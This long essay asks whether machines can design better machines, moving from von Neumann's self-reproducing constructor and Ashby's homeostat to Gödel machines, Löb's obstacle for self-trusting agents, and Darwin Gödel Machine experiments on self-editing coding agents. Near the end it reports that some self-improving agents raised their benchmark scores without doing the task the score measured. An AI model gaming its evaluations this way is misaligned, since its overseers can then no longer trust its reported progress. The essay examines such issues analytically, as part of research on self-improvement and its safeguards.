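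A 1940s experiment on newts shows how far the whole can determine the parts. The number of chromosome sets in a newt embryo affects the size of its cells, and embryos with five sets have fewer, larger cells than normal. A cross-section of the kidney duct normally contains three to five cells. It contained one to three stretched cells in embryos with five sets and five to eight small cells in embryos with a single set, but the duct stayed the same size. A builder given bricks of the wrong size would need a new plan. Drexler thought organisms could evolve because of this kind of mutual adjustment.

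Functionalists, who hold that what matters about a system is what it does, reject the distinction. In 1950 the cyberneticists Arturo Rosenblueth and Norbert Wiener argued that if a mechanical dog behaves like a living one, we must, to be consistent, say that both have purposes in the same sense. Nicholson replies that different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. In the eighteenth century, the engineer Jacques de Vaucanson built a mechanical duck that ate grain and later excreted, and it influenced scientific debate about digestion. An examination after his death revealed that the grain never reached the tail and that the duck excreted fake droppings loaded there beforehand.

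The duck is a weak example because a functionalist can say that it never behaved like a duck. It did not gain weight or starve, and a few days of observation would have shown the difference. Nicholson makes a better point when he says that self-maintenance is itself something organisms do and thermostats don't. The two sides are closer on this point than they appear, since a functionalist can add self-maintenance to the list of things a machine would have to do.

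Nicholson accepts that if synthetic biologists built a system from scratch that could produce, maintain and repair itself, it would act on its own behalf despite its artificial origin. People could therefore make such a system under this distinction, but today's machines don't meet its standard. SICA edits its own code, but it is still an ordinary machine by Nicholson's criteria, because it doesn't make its processors or generate its electricity, and it can sit unchanged on a disk for years.

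A machine also doesn't have to meet that standard to design other machines. Thompson's genetic algorithm served his interests without having any of its own. Lack of a self is a limitation for anyone who wants to create life, but it is an advantage for an engineer who wants a better circuit, because the machine has no ends that could compete with the engineer's. Whether a machine has a self matters more for control than for its ability to design. An organism works to its own standards, so people who keep cattle or grow wheat have to fit their purposes to those of the animal or plant. If engineers made machines whose survival depended on the machines' own activity, the engineers could no longer assume that the machines shared their purposes.

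Biologists and engineers have also replied that the critics have an outdated idea of machines. Bongard and Levin (2021), in *Living Things Are Not (20th Century) Machines*, agree that organisms differ from the machines of the last century, but propose updating the idea of a machine instead of giving it up. In Noema's *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)*, Levin complains that many people who insist on the difference never say which machines they mean. This is a reasonable complaint about the slogan that living things are not machines, but less so about Nicholson, who lists eleven specific differences. Levin and Watson (2025), in *Machines All the Way Up and Cognition All the Way Down*, add that even the abilities of cells that seem least machine-like depend on chemical, physical and electrical events.

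Nicholson thinks it is wrong to compare organisms to machines, but he also explains why biologists find the comparison so useful. A single part of an organism, such as a heart or an enzyme, is like a machine in that something else makes it, maintains it and benefits from it. Drexler's table of cables, clamps and motors is therefore a reasonable guide to the parts of a cell, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the whole cell is a factory.

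### Technology as opaque as nature

Nordmann's *Technology Naturalized* begins by contrasting Robert Hooke's view of nature with that of a nanotechnology brochure the US government published in 1999. In 1665 Hooke hoped that the microscope would reveal small machines in nature, as easy to understand as a loom. The brochure instead presents nature as a brilliant engineer whose skills people should acquire. Nordmann fears that Hooke's successors will make technology as hard to understand as nature.

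Nordmann tests a technology by asking what remains when people ignore how it works inside. A radio still has its dials and its sound, and most passengers don't know how a tram works but can tell whether it is running. If invisible sensors were scattered through the air, people would notice only the air, and they could not switch the sensors off or tell whether they had broken down. He thinks people would relate to such technology much as their ancestors related to disease and bad weather, which technology was supposed to overcome.

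This concern is more about the people who live with a technology than about those who make it. Nordmann grants that building such devices takes ordinary scientific understanding and control. He proposes that anyone who makes a device that moves or copies itself at the molecular scale should also develop a way to track it. Tracking would make sense only if the technology were both possible and controllable, so his argument amounts to a demand for better design. The argument applies less to software, because a program whose workings nobody can follow still has inputs, outputs and an off switch, at least while it stays on computers that its owners control.

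### From "if" to "then"

Nordmann also objects to how people talk about technologies that do not exist. *If and Then* (Nordmann, 2007) describes sentences that begin with a possibility and end with a demand. For example, if molecular manufacturing became feasible within 20 to 50 years, it might bring abundance, so we must prepare now for a new kind of economy. By the end, the speaker is treating the possibility as a certainty. Nordmann thinks this wastes attention that should go to technologies already in use.

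One cause of the confusion is treating physical possibility as if it were technical possibility. A thing is physically possible if no law of nature forbids it, and technically possible if people can build it. *Against nanoethics*, a post on Jones's blog Soft Machines, quotes Nordmann's complaint about having to believe that people will soon build anything that does not "contradict outright a few laws of nature". Lem's case for design also moves from physical to technical possibility, by assuming that the designer knows enough.

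Arguments for an intelligence explosion can go wrong in the same way when someone takes the first premise for granted and discusses only what follows. Chalmers avoids this by stating each "if" as a separate premise that readers can reject. Nordmann also criticises graphs that extend Moore's law from computer chips to technology as a whole. The chip industry used the law as a plan and worked to meet it, so the law's success there is no evidence that other technologies will develop at the same pace.

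Michelfelder (2011), in *Dirty hands, speculative minds, and smart machines*, defends speculation, arguing that it can reveal neglected values, suggest new ways to frame an issue and raise questions that nobody would otherwise ask. Another argument for speculation is that an unlikely disaster can be worth preparing for if it would be bad enough, and preparations that begin only when the technology arrives may come too late.

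Nordmann's examples show how hard it is to know which speculations deserve attention. Besides molecular manufacturing, they include the proposal that if machines come to act more independently, criminal law should hold them responsible. Nineteen years later there is still no molecular factory, but coding agents edit files and run programs without a person approving each step, and who should answer for their mistakes is now a practical question. Dismissing both ideas in 2007 would have saved some effort on molecular manufacturing, but it would also have lost nineteen years in which to work on the question of responsibility. Because the two speculations have the same form, a reader in 2007 could have judged which one to take seriously only from evidence about the technologies themselves.

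## Can a machine build something more complicated than itself?

A lathe is more complicated than the screws it cuts, and a car factory is more complicated than a car. If this were a general rule, machines could only build simpler machines, and no machine could design a better successor. Quotewise's *John von Neumann* reprints von Neumann's account of the reasoning behind the rule. A machine that builds another needs a complete description of it and rules for carrying out the work, so it seems that the builder must be more complicated.

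Living things are an exception to this rule. In a passage that Freitas and Merkle quote, von Neumann observed that organisms do "one degree better than self-reproduction", because today's organisms descend from far simpler ones that could not have contained a description of them. He wanted machines to do the same. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a history of early work on self-copying machines, he hoped that they would eventually become complex enough to solve difficult scientific and engineering problems.

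### Von Neumann's construction

Alan Turing had shown in the 1930s that one computer can do the work of any other if it has a description of the other computer. Von Neumann applied this idea to building. He imagined a machine surrounded by a large supply of simple parts, with three components:

- The constructor, A, reads a description of any machine and builds that machine from the parts.
- The copier, B, makes a second copy of any description without interpreting it.
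- The controller, C, runs A and B in turn, puts the copied description into the new machine and releases it.

D stands for these three together, and φ(X) for the description of a machine X. To make D copy itself, someone gives it φ(D), its own description. A reads φ(D) and builds a second D with an empty slot for a description. B copies φ(D), and C puts the copy into the slot, which completes a second D + φ(D).

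The whole machine is D + φ(D), but φ(D) only has to describe D, because von Neumann used it in two ways. A follows it as instructions, and B copies its row of marks without interpreting them. If φ(D) had to describe the whole machine, it would also have to describe itself. Adding that description would make it longer, the added part would need describing too, and so on, so no finite description would be long enough.

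An English sentence can do something similar:

> Write the next phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the next phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this sentence writes it out again. The phrase in quotation marks supplies both the instruction and the quotation of the new copy. Programmers use the same trick to write programs that print their own code.

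The constructor can also be much simpler than what it builds, just as one printer can print a leaflet or an encyclopedia. A more complicated product needs a longer description but not a different constructor. This only partly answers the old intuition, because the constructor and the description together contain all the information for the product. Mathematicians can measure an object's complexity by the length of the shortest program that prints a full description of it. By that measure, a machine with no outside input can make something only slightly more complex than itself and its instructions combined. A lineage of machines can become much more complex in this sense only if something from outside changes the description.

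### How a change is inherited

Suppose the description covers D and another machine F, such as a pump. D then builds a copy of itself with a pump attached. If B makes a mistake that changes F to F′ in the copied description, the child still has the old pump, but it builds offspring with the new one. Every later generation inherits the change, because B now copies the altered description. Damage to the pump itself is not inherited, because A builds only from the description.

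Von Neumann expected most changes to the description of D to be fatal, because they would damage the machinery that does the copying. A change to F leaves that machinery intact. The resulting F′ may have more parts than F, so a machine can have descendants more complicated than itself.

He presented this scheme in 1948, five years before James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA. Cells turned out to be organised similarly, and Freitas and Merkle match the parts as follows.

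| Von Neumann's machine | Living cell |
|---|---|
| Constructor A | Ribosomes, which build proteins, and the machinery that supports them |
| Copier B | DNA polymerases, the enzymes that copy DNA |
| Controller C | Molecules that switch genes on and off |
| Description | DNA |

Cells also use their description twice. They read genes to make proteins, and before they divide they copy all their DNA, including stretches they never read. The match is not exact, and von Neumann suspected that genes contain general cues instead of a complete description. But the scheme helps explain how evolution could produce such different organisms from the same basic chemistry. The physicist Freeman Dyson, quoted in *From Idea to Reality*, pointed out that evolution could extend the instructions without redesigning the machinery that carries them out.

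Copying mistakes can also make a lineage deteriorate. If a description has a million symbols and each has a one in a million chance of changing, only 37% of copies are perfect. Longer descriptions need more accurate copying. Adding a second machine to check the first would leave the second unchecked.

In the discussion after his 1948 lecture, von Neumann described a better arrangement, in which three machines compare results after every step and continue with the majority's answer. If each machine makes one error in ten billion steps, a single machine makes about a hundred errors in a task of a trillion steps. The three together fail only if two err at the same step, and the chance of that during the whole task is about one in 33 million. A machine can therefore be far more reliable than its components, so decline through accumulated errors is not inevitable.

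### The threshold of complexity

Von Neumann conjectured that machines below some threshold of complexity can make only simpler machines, as the old intuition holds, while machines above it can make equally or more complicated ones, as living things do. Copying alone can be much simpler. Crystals, for example, reproduce their structure as they grow but don't become more elaborate. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* therefore describes the threshold as the minimum complexity for evolution through inherited variation.

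Von Neumann's construction supports the conjecture for machines above the threshold. He worked out a detailed version on a grid of squares, each of which is in one of 29 states and changes state according to its neighbours. The machine and its description take up about 200,000 squares, and no computer of the 1950s could have run the machine. *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine* (Pesavento, 1995) described the first working version, with some simplifications.

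The other half, that everything below some threshold must decline, is harder to establish. Von Neumann had no exact measure of what he called "complication", and he left open how simple a self-copying machine could be. In the 1980s the computer scientist Christopher Langton made a loop of 86 squares that copies itself but cannot build anything else. Its copies are no more complicated than it is, so it doesn't refute the conjecture, but it shows that copying needs far less than von Neumann's design. The same may be true of evolving. Many biologists think life began with molecules that served as both machine and description. If so, early evolution did not need a separate constructor and copier.

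*The Von Neumann Threshold of Self-Reproducing Systems* proves that a threshold exists within one formal theory. The theory gives each system a "generation rank", which reflects its ability to produce offspring that can reproduce in turn. In most cases, rank falls from parent to offspring and never recovers, which is the decline von Neumann described. But rank concerns the ability to reproduce, so the proof doesn't show how many parts a machine needs before its descendants can become more complicated. *Complexity vs Complication* argues that complexity depends more on a system's qualities than on its size. If so, there may be no such number.

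### Where the extra design comes from

Von Neumann's scheme explains how an improvement could be inherited, but not how a machine could become better than its designer intended, since random changes to a description usually make a machine worse. Ashby took up that question in a 1952 paper, "Can a Mechanical Chess-player Outplay its Designer?" He thought a machine that learns from experience can contain more design than its maker put into it, which a traditional argument for the existence of God assumes is impossible. The builder gives the machine a source of random variety and a way to keep whatever wins. The results of its games then provide information the builder never had, so the design of the finished player comes from both the builder and the environment.

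*Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (Ashby, 1956) compares this with the amplification of physical power. A stoker who shovels coal into a furnace can drive a whole factory, because a small effort releases the much larger energy in the coal, even though a medieval engineer who knew about levers and pulleys might have said that no machine could do more work than its operator. Ashby argued that selection can be amplified in the same way. Someone who chooses between two plumbers makes a one-bit selection. A secretary who then finds the chosen plumber's number among 50,000 in a directory makes a 15.6-bit selection (log<sub>2</sub> 50,000 ≈ 15.6). The other 14.6 bits come from the directory, which neither of them compiled.

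Ashby built a device called the homeostat to demonstrate the principle. It had four linked units, each with a needle. Whenever the needles did not settle in the middle, the device changed its internal settings until they did. The settings came from a table of random numbers and allowed about 300,000 combinations. Ashby specified where the needles should rest but did not know in advance which combinations would keep them there.

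Random search of this kind soon becomes impractical. Ashby considered a problem with a thousand components, each with a hundred possible values. Testing every combination would take 100<sup>1,000</sup> trials. If the components can be tested separately, 100,000 trials are enough, which would take a little over a day at one per second. Ashby expected most practical problems to lie between these extremes, because their parts affect each other only some of the time.

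Later chess programs have confirmed that a machine can outplay its designer. AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind announced in 2017, learned by playing against itself and then beat one of the strongest existing programs. It was given the rules but no human games to study, so it got almost no information about chess from outside. If a simple formula had generated its random moves, the finished player would be no more complex than the short program that produced it, when complexity is measured by the length of the shortest description. But nobody could have written that player directly. The shortest description is probably the wrong measure for judging whether machines can design better machines, because it ignores the computation needed to get from the program to the result.

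### Ashby's argument against self-organisation

*Principles of the self-organizing system* (Ashby, 1962), published ten years after the chess paper, seems to contradict it. Berrisford (2017), in *More on self-organisation varieties*, quotes Ashby as saying that "no machine can be self-organizing" in the sense of changing from a bad way of behaving to a good one.

The argument depends on Ashby's use of "organisation" to mean the rule that takes a machine from each state to the next. For example, a machine might hold a number and have a dial. With the dial at 1, it doubles the number at every step, and with the dial at 2, it adds one. When the number passes 100, the dial moves from 1 to 2. The machine follows the same rule throughout, even though it seems to change its rule when the dial moves. That rule is to check the dial, double or add one accordingly, and move the dial when the number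 passes 100.

If a machine's state s determines its rule f<sub>s</sub>, its next state is f<sub>s</sub>(s). This depends only on s, so it is the same as g(s) for some fixed rule g. The rule can really change only if something outside the machine changes it, and then the machine has not organised itself. Treating the outside influence as part of the machine doesn't help, because the larger machine also has a fixed rule.

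The logic is sound, but *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* objects that most people mean something else by self-organisation. When SICA, the coding agent, edits its own code, the processor still follows the same basic instructions, so by Ashby's definition SICA's organisation stays the same. But the edited program may solve more tasks, and its makers want to know whether it does. Gershenson and Heylighen, in *When Can we Call a System Self-organizing?*, argue that the same system can appear to be organising or disorganising itself, depending on the level at which an observer describes it.

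Ashby's argument therefore sets no limit on how much a machine can improve. It is more useful as a reminder to ask what stays fixed while a program rewrites itself, which may include the hardware, the tests or the procedure for choosing between versions. The chess paper is consistent with this, because it also attributes the finished player partly to the environment.

### Making every part

Von Neumann assumed that his machine would find its parts ready-made, and he knew this could make the problem trivial. He warned that by choosing parts that are too large, "you lose the problem at the moment of defining it". For example, a robot that clips two half-robots together has copied itself only in a very weak sense. *From Idea to Reality* adds that his design included neither a source of energy nor a way to repair damage.

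*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes a "seed" factory that a NASA study group planned in the summer of 1980. The factory would weigh about 100 tons, land on the Moon, mine the soil for raw materials and build a copy of itself in about a year. If every copy did the same, there would be 1,024 factories after ten years and more than a million after twenty. The group recommended that NASA have such a factory running early in the twenty-first century, but nobody has built one.

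The main obstacle is achieving closure, which means that a factory can make everything it consists of. To check this, an engineer would list every part of every machine, down to the screws, and ask whether the factory can make enough of each one in time. If it can't make a ball bearing, the engineer adds a machine that can. But some of that machine's parts may require still more machines. The list stops growing only if new machines consist mostly of parts that the factory can already make. The factory also needs enough energy, and enough information to control the work.

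Earlier studies estimated that ordinary, non-replicating factories in space could achieve 90–96% closure. The remaining 4–10% were "vitamin parts", such as microchips and precision instruments, which are light but hard to make. If these percentages refer to weight, each new lunar factory would need between four and ten tons of parts from Earth. That is manageable for one factory, but in the twentieth year of doubling there would be about half a million new factories, which would need between two and five million tons. Exponential growth therefore depends on making the last few per cent on the Moon too, and those parts are the hardest to make. One of the machines that print the most advanced microchips weighs about 180 tons, more than the whole lunar seed.

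Devices on Earth have made some progress with assembly but much less with closure. RepRap, a 3D printer that the engineer Adrian Bowyer began developing in 2005, prints many of its own plastic parts, but people have to buy the motors and electronics and put the printer together. In 2025, engineers at Columbia University demonstrated robots that grow by adding motorised bars with magnetic ends, which can crawl and join up. A pyramid of six bars picked up a seventh, used it as a walking stick and went downhill about two-thirds faster than before. This robot improved its own body but could not make another bar, which contains a battery, motors and a circuit board.

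Software avoids this problem as long as existing computers can run it. An AI system could design a more capable successor without making any hardware, unless the successor needed a new kind of chip.

### Rosen's argument about organisms

The American theoretical biologist Robert Rosen thought that a different kind of closure separates organisms from all machines. In *Life Itself* (1991), he started with metabolism, which he wrote as a process f that turns materials A into products B. In a cell, enzymes carry out this process, but they wear out, so the cell needs a second process, Φ, to replace them. Whatever carries out Φ also wears out and needs a third process to replace it, which seems to lead to another infinite regress.

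Rosen held that organisms end it by forming a loop, in which the products of metabolism help to make the processes that maintain metabolism. He called such a system "closed to efficient causation", meaning that the system itself produces everything in it that makes something. He defined a machine as a system that a computer can simulate completely. He argued that the parts of such a system can each be understood without the others, so it cannot contain a loop in which every part depends on the rest. If he was right, no machine is alive and no computer can fully simulate an organism.

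Rosen made a related objection to self-copying machines in 1959. If a machine is a function that turns inputs into products, he argued, nobody can define the function before defining the set of its possible products. But a machine that builds itself belongs to that set, so each definition seems to need the other first. Von Neumann's construction avoids this circle because D exists before anyone writes its description, φ(D), and adding the description doesn't alter D. Pesavento's working version confirms there is no paradox.

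The later argument is harder to assess because Rosen's definitions are hard to interpret. In 2006 Dominique Chu and Weng Kin Ho concluded that his central proof was invalid. Rosen's former student Aloisius Louie replied that they had misread the definitions. In 2009 Matteo Mossio, Giuseppe Longo and John Stewart expressed Rosen's loop in the lambda calculus, a simple mathematical language that can describe any computation. If they expressed it correctly, a computer can represent the loop.

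The critics have the better case, because mutual dependence does not in general prevent computation. The equation x = 1 + x/2 defines x in terms of itself, but it has the solution x = 2. Engineers routinely simulate systems in which every quantity depends on all the others. Rosen would need to show why the loop in an organism is different, and his proof doesn't clearly do so.

A defender of Rosen can reply that a simulated stomach digests nothing, and that a program representing Rosen's loop does not maintain itself. This is Nicholson's distinction, and it doesn't support Rosen's stronger claim because it allows for a machine that does maintain itself. Bich and Arnellos make a similar distinction in *Autopoiesis, Autonomy and Organizational Biology*, where they criticise attempts to explain living things in Ashby's terms and argue that a living system is inherently unstable and has to produce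 itself. Ashby's homeostat only adjusted its settings and never had to replace its own wires. Von Neumann's machine can't replace its worn parts either, but it can build a machine more complicated than itself.

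## Can a system tell that a change to itself is an improvement?

Von Neumann's machine could pass on a change to its description, but only the fate of its descendants would show whether the change was an improvement. A program that rewrites itself needs to catch a bad rewrite sooner, because the rewrite can damage the part that would have detected the mistake. The program can look for a proof that the change is an improvement before making it, or it can make the change in a copy and test the copy.

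### Proof before the change

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, worked out what a program would need in order to rely on proof alone. A Gödel machine, which takes its name from the logician Kurt Gödel, has one part that works on the machine's task and another that searches for proofs about the whole program, including the search itself. The machine starts with axioms that describe:

- how each instruction changes the state of the hardware
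- the program's own initial code
- whatever its builders know about its surroundings, including probabilities
- which events count as rewards and what each action costs
- the goal, which is usually to maximise the total reward the machine can expect in the rest of its life

A program can contain a description of its own code for the same reason that a program can print itself. The proof searcher produces candidate rewrites, each with an attempted proof. The machine carries out a rewrite only after it has proved this inequality, in which u is the expected future reward:

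u(switch to the rewrite now) > u(keep the present program and go on searching)

The right-hand side is harder to exceed than it looks, because the value of carrying on includes anything the search would find later. Suppose the machine has 1,000 hours left and earns one point an hour. If a rewrite takes ten hours to install and doubles the rate, switching now earns 1,980 points, compared with 1,000 if the machine never changes. But if the search would find a rewrite after 100 hours that triples the rate and also takes ten hours to install, waiting earns 100 + 890 × 3 = 2,770 points. Switching now would then be a mistake if the first rewrite ended the search.

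Schmidhuber's optimality theorem follows almost immediately. If the axioms are consistent, any rewrite the machine makes is worth more than waiting for the search to produce a different one. The machine therefore doesn't get stuck at a local optimum by accepting the first small gain. It only has to prove which option has the higher value, which doesn't always require calculating both values. For example, doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is almost certainly worth the short time the rewrite takes.

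The theorem covers only the rewrites the machine makes, and the machine might never make any. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine has to pass over improvements whose value it cannot prove. Other improvements have proofs that take too long to find. The initial searcher runs every possible proof-writing program and gives longer programs a smaller share of the time. If the program that would find the right proof has 20 instructions, each chosen from 50 possibilities, the search can take about 50<sup>20</sup>, or 10<sup>34</sup>, times as long as running that program alone. The machine may replace its searcher with a faster one, but it first has to find a proof that the replacement is an improvement.

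The axioms are a more serious difficulty. They have to be true as well as consistent, and nobody has true axioms for most of what a useful machine deals with. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a new testing tool for a coding agent. The tool might help the agent or confuse it, depending on how the underlying language model was trained, and no known axioms would settle which. Programmers cannot prove that a change to an agent's instructions will help it fix more bugs, although they can prove that a faster sorting routine gives the same output as the old one, and a self-rewriting program could safely rely on proofs of that kind.

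### Löb's obstacle

Even a machine with perfect axioms would have trouble trusting a successor that reasons as it does. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013 while studying agents that build similar or slightly better versions of themselves, which then build further versions. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* compares this succession to a repeating pattern of tiles.

Suppose an agent acts only when it has proved that the action is safe. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same axioms. It can't foresee every situation the successor will meet, so it needs a general guarantee that any action the successor proves safe really is safe. This guarantee seems easy to obtain, because the agent already relies on those axioms.

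Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, rules the guarantee out. In the form given by *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020), if a system can prove "if X is provable, then X", it can prove X. The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "If L is provable, then X." Assume that the system has proved that X is true if it is provable. It can then reason as follows:

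1. Suppose that L is provable. It is then also provable that L is provable, because checking a proof is a mechanical task.
2. L, together with the fact that L is provable, implies X. So X is provable.
3. By the assumption, X is true if it is provable. So if L is provable, X is true.
4. Step 3 is the sentence L, so the system has now proved L.
5. L is therefore provable, and by step 3, X is true.

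The system has proved X using no facts about X except the assumption. In the agent's case, X is "this action is safe", and the guarantee includes the assumption for every action. An agent that could prove the guarantee could therefore prove every action safe, including the dangerous ones, so an agent whose axioms are sound can never prove the guarantee.

One way around the obstacle is to give the first agent an extra axiom stating that its successor's axioms are sound. The successor must do without that axiom and needs another, weaker one to trust its own successor. An agent that starts with ten such axioms can produce ten generations of trusted successors, but each generation reasons from a weaker set of axioms than the one before, even though the aim is for them to improve.

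*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the second agent prove theorems but not act. For a self-rewriting program, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) traces the obstacle to three standard rules about knowledge and belief. These rules, combined with sentences like L, make many of the usual models of rational agents inconsistent. It offers two logics that avoid this. Demski, in *Understanding Trust*, drops the requirement for proof and looks for conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility would keep their important properties, such as safeguards, when they modify themselves.

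The obstacle matters less for a machine that only compares two options. A Gödel machine has to show that its new program is better than its old one. Since both may rely on the same axioms, this could be easier than showing that the axioms never lead to false conclusions. The obstacle matters most to anyone who wants certainty over an unlimited number of rewrites. A test that lets through one harmful rewrite in every thousand is more likely than not to have let one through by the 700th.

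### Testing instead of proving

The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces Schmidhuber's proof with a test. It starts with one simple coding agent, which has a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files, and it keeps an archive of that agent and its descendants. Each iteration has four steps:

1. The program picks a parent from the archive. Agents with high scores have a better chance, as do agents with few offspring so far, but any agent can be picked.
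2. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at programming tasks and proposes one new feature for itself.
3. The parent edits a copy of its own code to add the feature.
4. The program tests the new agent. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The tests came from two public benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of real problems from open-source Python projects, and people have checked that each one is solvable. Polyglot consists of smaller exercises in several programming languages. Each new agent first tried ten tasks, and only promising agents went on to larger sets, which saved money.

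The starting agent solved 20% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, and after 80 iterations the best agent solved 50%. On Polyglot, the success rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The underlying language model stayed the same, so every gain came from changes to the harness, such as viewing selected lines of a file instead of all of it, or making several attempts and picking the best. How an idea was implemented also mattered. Two agents that added finer-grained editing in different ways scored 23.3% and 40.5%. A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost a lot in model fees.

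Zhang and colleagues also tested versions with one part removed. In one, the original agent made all the changes, so better agents never made changes themselves. Another had no archive, and each agent descended from the latest working one. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) collects the results, along with those of a version that chose parents greedily.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot, 50-task sample |
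|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20% | 14% |
| Full system | 50% | 38% |
| Greedy choice of parents | 39.7% | 30% |
| Original agent makes every change | 39% | 28% |
| No archive | 23% | 14% |

The archive made the larger difference. Two ancestors of the best agent on SWE-bench, from iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. A system that kept only improvements would have discarded both. By keeping such agents, the archive lets the search pass through worse versions to reach better ones, which natural populations often cannot do. The archive also helps because agents can lose the ability to edit code when they modify themselves. Only 51.3% of new agents kept that ability in the full system, and 32.5% did without the archive.

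The Polyglot scores show that the top score in a search can overstate how good the winning agent is. The best agent solved 38% of the 50-task sample used during the search but only 30.7% of the whole benchmark, although the starting agent did equally well on both. Some of this gap is luck. If 80 agents all had a true success rate of 40%, the luckiest would still score about 55% on a set of 60 tasks. Liu and colleagues describe statistical rules that reduce the risk of mistaking luck for improvement, for instance by comparing the old and new versions on the same tasks and limiting how often the system accepts a change that doesn't help. These rules give less certainty than a proof but more than a score alone.

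A score can also be high for the wrong reason. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* reports that some agents raised their score without doing the task the score was supposed to measure. No statistical rule would detect this, because the score did go up.

Much of the improvement was nevertheless real. Zhang and colleagues ran the best SWE-bench agent with a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without further changes, and it solved 59.5% of the tasks. The starting agent solved 19% with the same model. The best agent also solved 28.9% of Polyglot, a benchmark that was not used to evolve it.

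It is less certain that the agents also became better at improving themselves. Zhang and colleagues assume they did, because editing one's own code is a programming task. This is supported by the version in which the original agent made every change, where gains soon tapered off. But *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) points out that such a comparison tests whether letting the improver change is useful, without directly comparing an early improver with a late one. *Dalek* (2026) cites an experiment in which evolving the harness did not consistently beat using the same computing budget on the tasks themselves.

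### Judging an agent by its descendants

An agent's programming score appears to be a weak measure of its ability to improve, judged by how well its descendants score. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) compared each agent's own score, which the Darwin Gödel Machine uses to predict promise, with the best score among its descendants. On a 60-task sample of SWE-bench Verified, the correlation was 0.285, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship, so an agent's own score accounted for only about 8% of the variation in its descendants' best results.

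The Huxley-Gödel Machine pools the results of an agent and all its descendants, a group that biologists call a clade:

promise of agent a = successes in a's clade / (successes + failures in a's clade)

Suppose agent A has solved six of ten tasks and its descendants 15 of 50, while agent B has solved four of ten and its descendants 30 of 50. A has the better score, but its promise is 21/60, or 0.35, while B's is 34/60, or 0.57, so the program is more likely to breed from B. The choice is partly random so that agents with few descendants still get a chance. This measure had a correlation of 0.778 with the best later score, even though Wang and colleagues left out the branch containing the best descendant to keep the score being predicted out of the measure.

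From the same starting score of 40%, the newer Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7% and the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3%. The difference is two tasks out of 60, too small to show which is better, but the Huxley-Gödel Machine used less than half the processor time. In a longer run on all 500 tasks, it raised a stronger starting agent's score from 53.2% to 61.4%.

The method selects for evolvability much more directly than natural evolution does. Both have to wait for descendants to appear, but the program can return to a promising ancestor and produce more descendants from it, which natural evolution cannot do once an animal is dead.

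Wang and colleagues also proved that a system that knew exactly how promising each clade was could make the same choices as a Gödel machine. Their proof assumes that only the final agent matters, that tests can be repeated under identical conditions and that finding proofs takes no resources. Schmidhuber designed his machine for a single run that can't be repeated, in which searching for proofs uses up time. The link between the two ideas therefore depends mainly on assuming away what made the original problem hard.

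A further variant improves the edits themselves. In *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an agent can look for a weakness that recurs across several of its failures, or study how an agent from another lineage handled a task that the first agent failed. Agents built on a small open model raised their success rate on Polyglot from 50.8% to 93.3% without any change to the model. The system also removes a restriction that Lem complained about in evolution, where a solution found by one species stays in its own lineage.

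### Letting the improver change

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the step that turns an agent's logs into a proposal for the next change, and agents could not change that step. The system also relied on agents getting better at editing their own code as they got better at programming. An agent that evolved to write better poetry would not get better at rewriting its own code.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines the part that does the task and the part that proposes changes in one program, and the agent can edit all of it. On Polyglot, the success rate rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, about the same gain as before. The system also worked outside programming. The table gives scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for test tasks the agents had not seen during the search.

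| Task | Starting agent | Best agents | Existing hand-made solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting whether a conference accepted a paper | 0 | 0.710 | 0.630 |
| Designing rewards that train a simulated four-legged robot | 0.060 | 0.372 | 0.348 |

The first starting score makes the progress look larger than it was, because the original agent failed only because it gave its answers in the wrong format. When people adapted the older system to each task by hand, it scored 0.590 and 0.348, which were not statistically significantly different from the new system's scores. So automatic changes to the improver did about as well as a human engineer's changes.

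A second experiment tested the improver directly. The experimenters took improvers that had developed on paper review and robot training, froze them, and gave each 50 attempts to produce an agent that could grade solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. The original improver and those from the older system typically achieved nothing. The improvers developed on the other tasks produced large gains, nearly all of which came from the improver rather than the agent transferred with it. These improvers had added features such as a lasting memory and a record of which changes had worked.

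This is good evidence that a system can get better at improving, and that this ability can carry over to a new subject. However, the starting agent was easy to beat because it again failed to give its answers in the right format. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues state that they have not shown improvement that speeds itself up, and in their main experiments people still set the tests and the rule for choosing parents.

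The language model a system uses also matters. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* reports that STOP, an earlier program that rewrote its own improver, produced a better improver with GPT-4 but not with the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. A system may need to be quite capable already before it can improve its own improver.

### Letting the evaluator change

A fixed test stops being useful once every new version passes it, and some work, such as writing a scientific paper, has no automatic test. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026), the evaluators evolve along with the systems they evaluate. The name comes from a hypothesis that the biologist Leigh Van Valen proposed in 1973. It holds that species must keep adapting just to survive because their rivals also evolve, much as the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass* has to run to stay in the same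 place (University of Cambridge, *The Red Queen hypothesis*).

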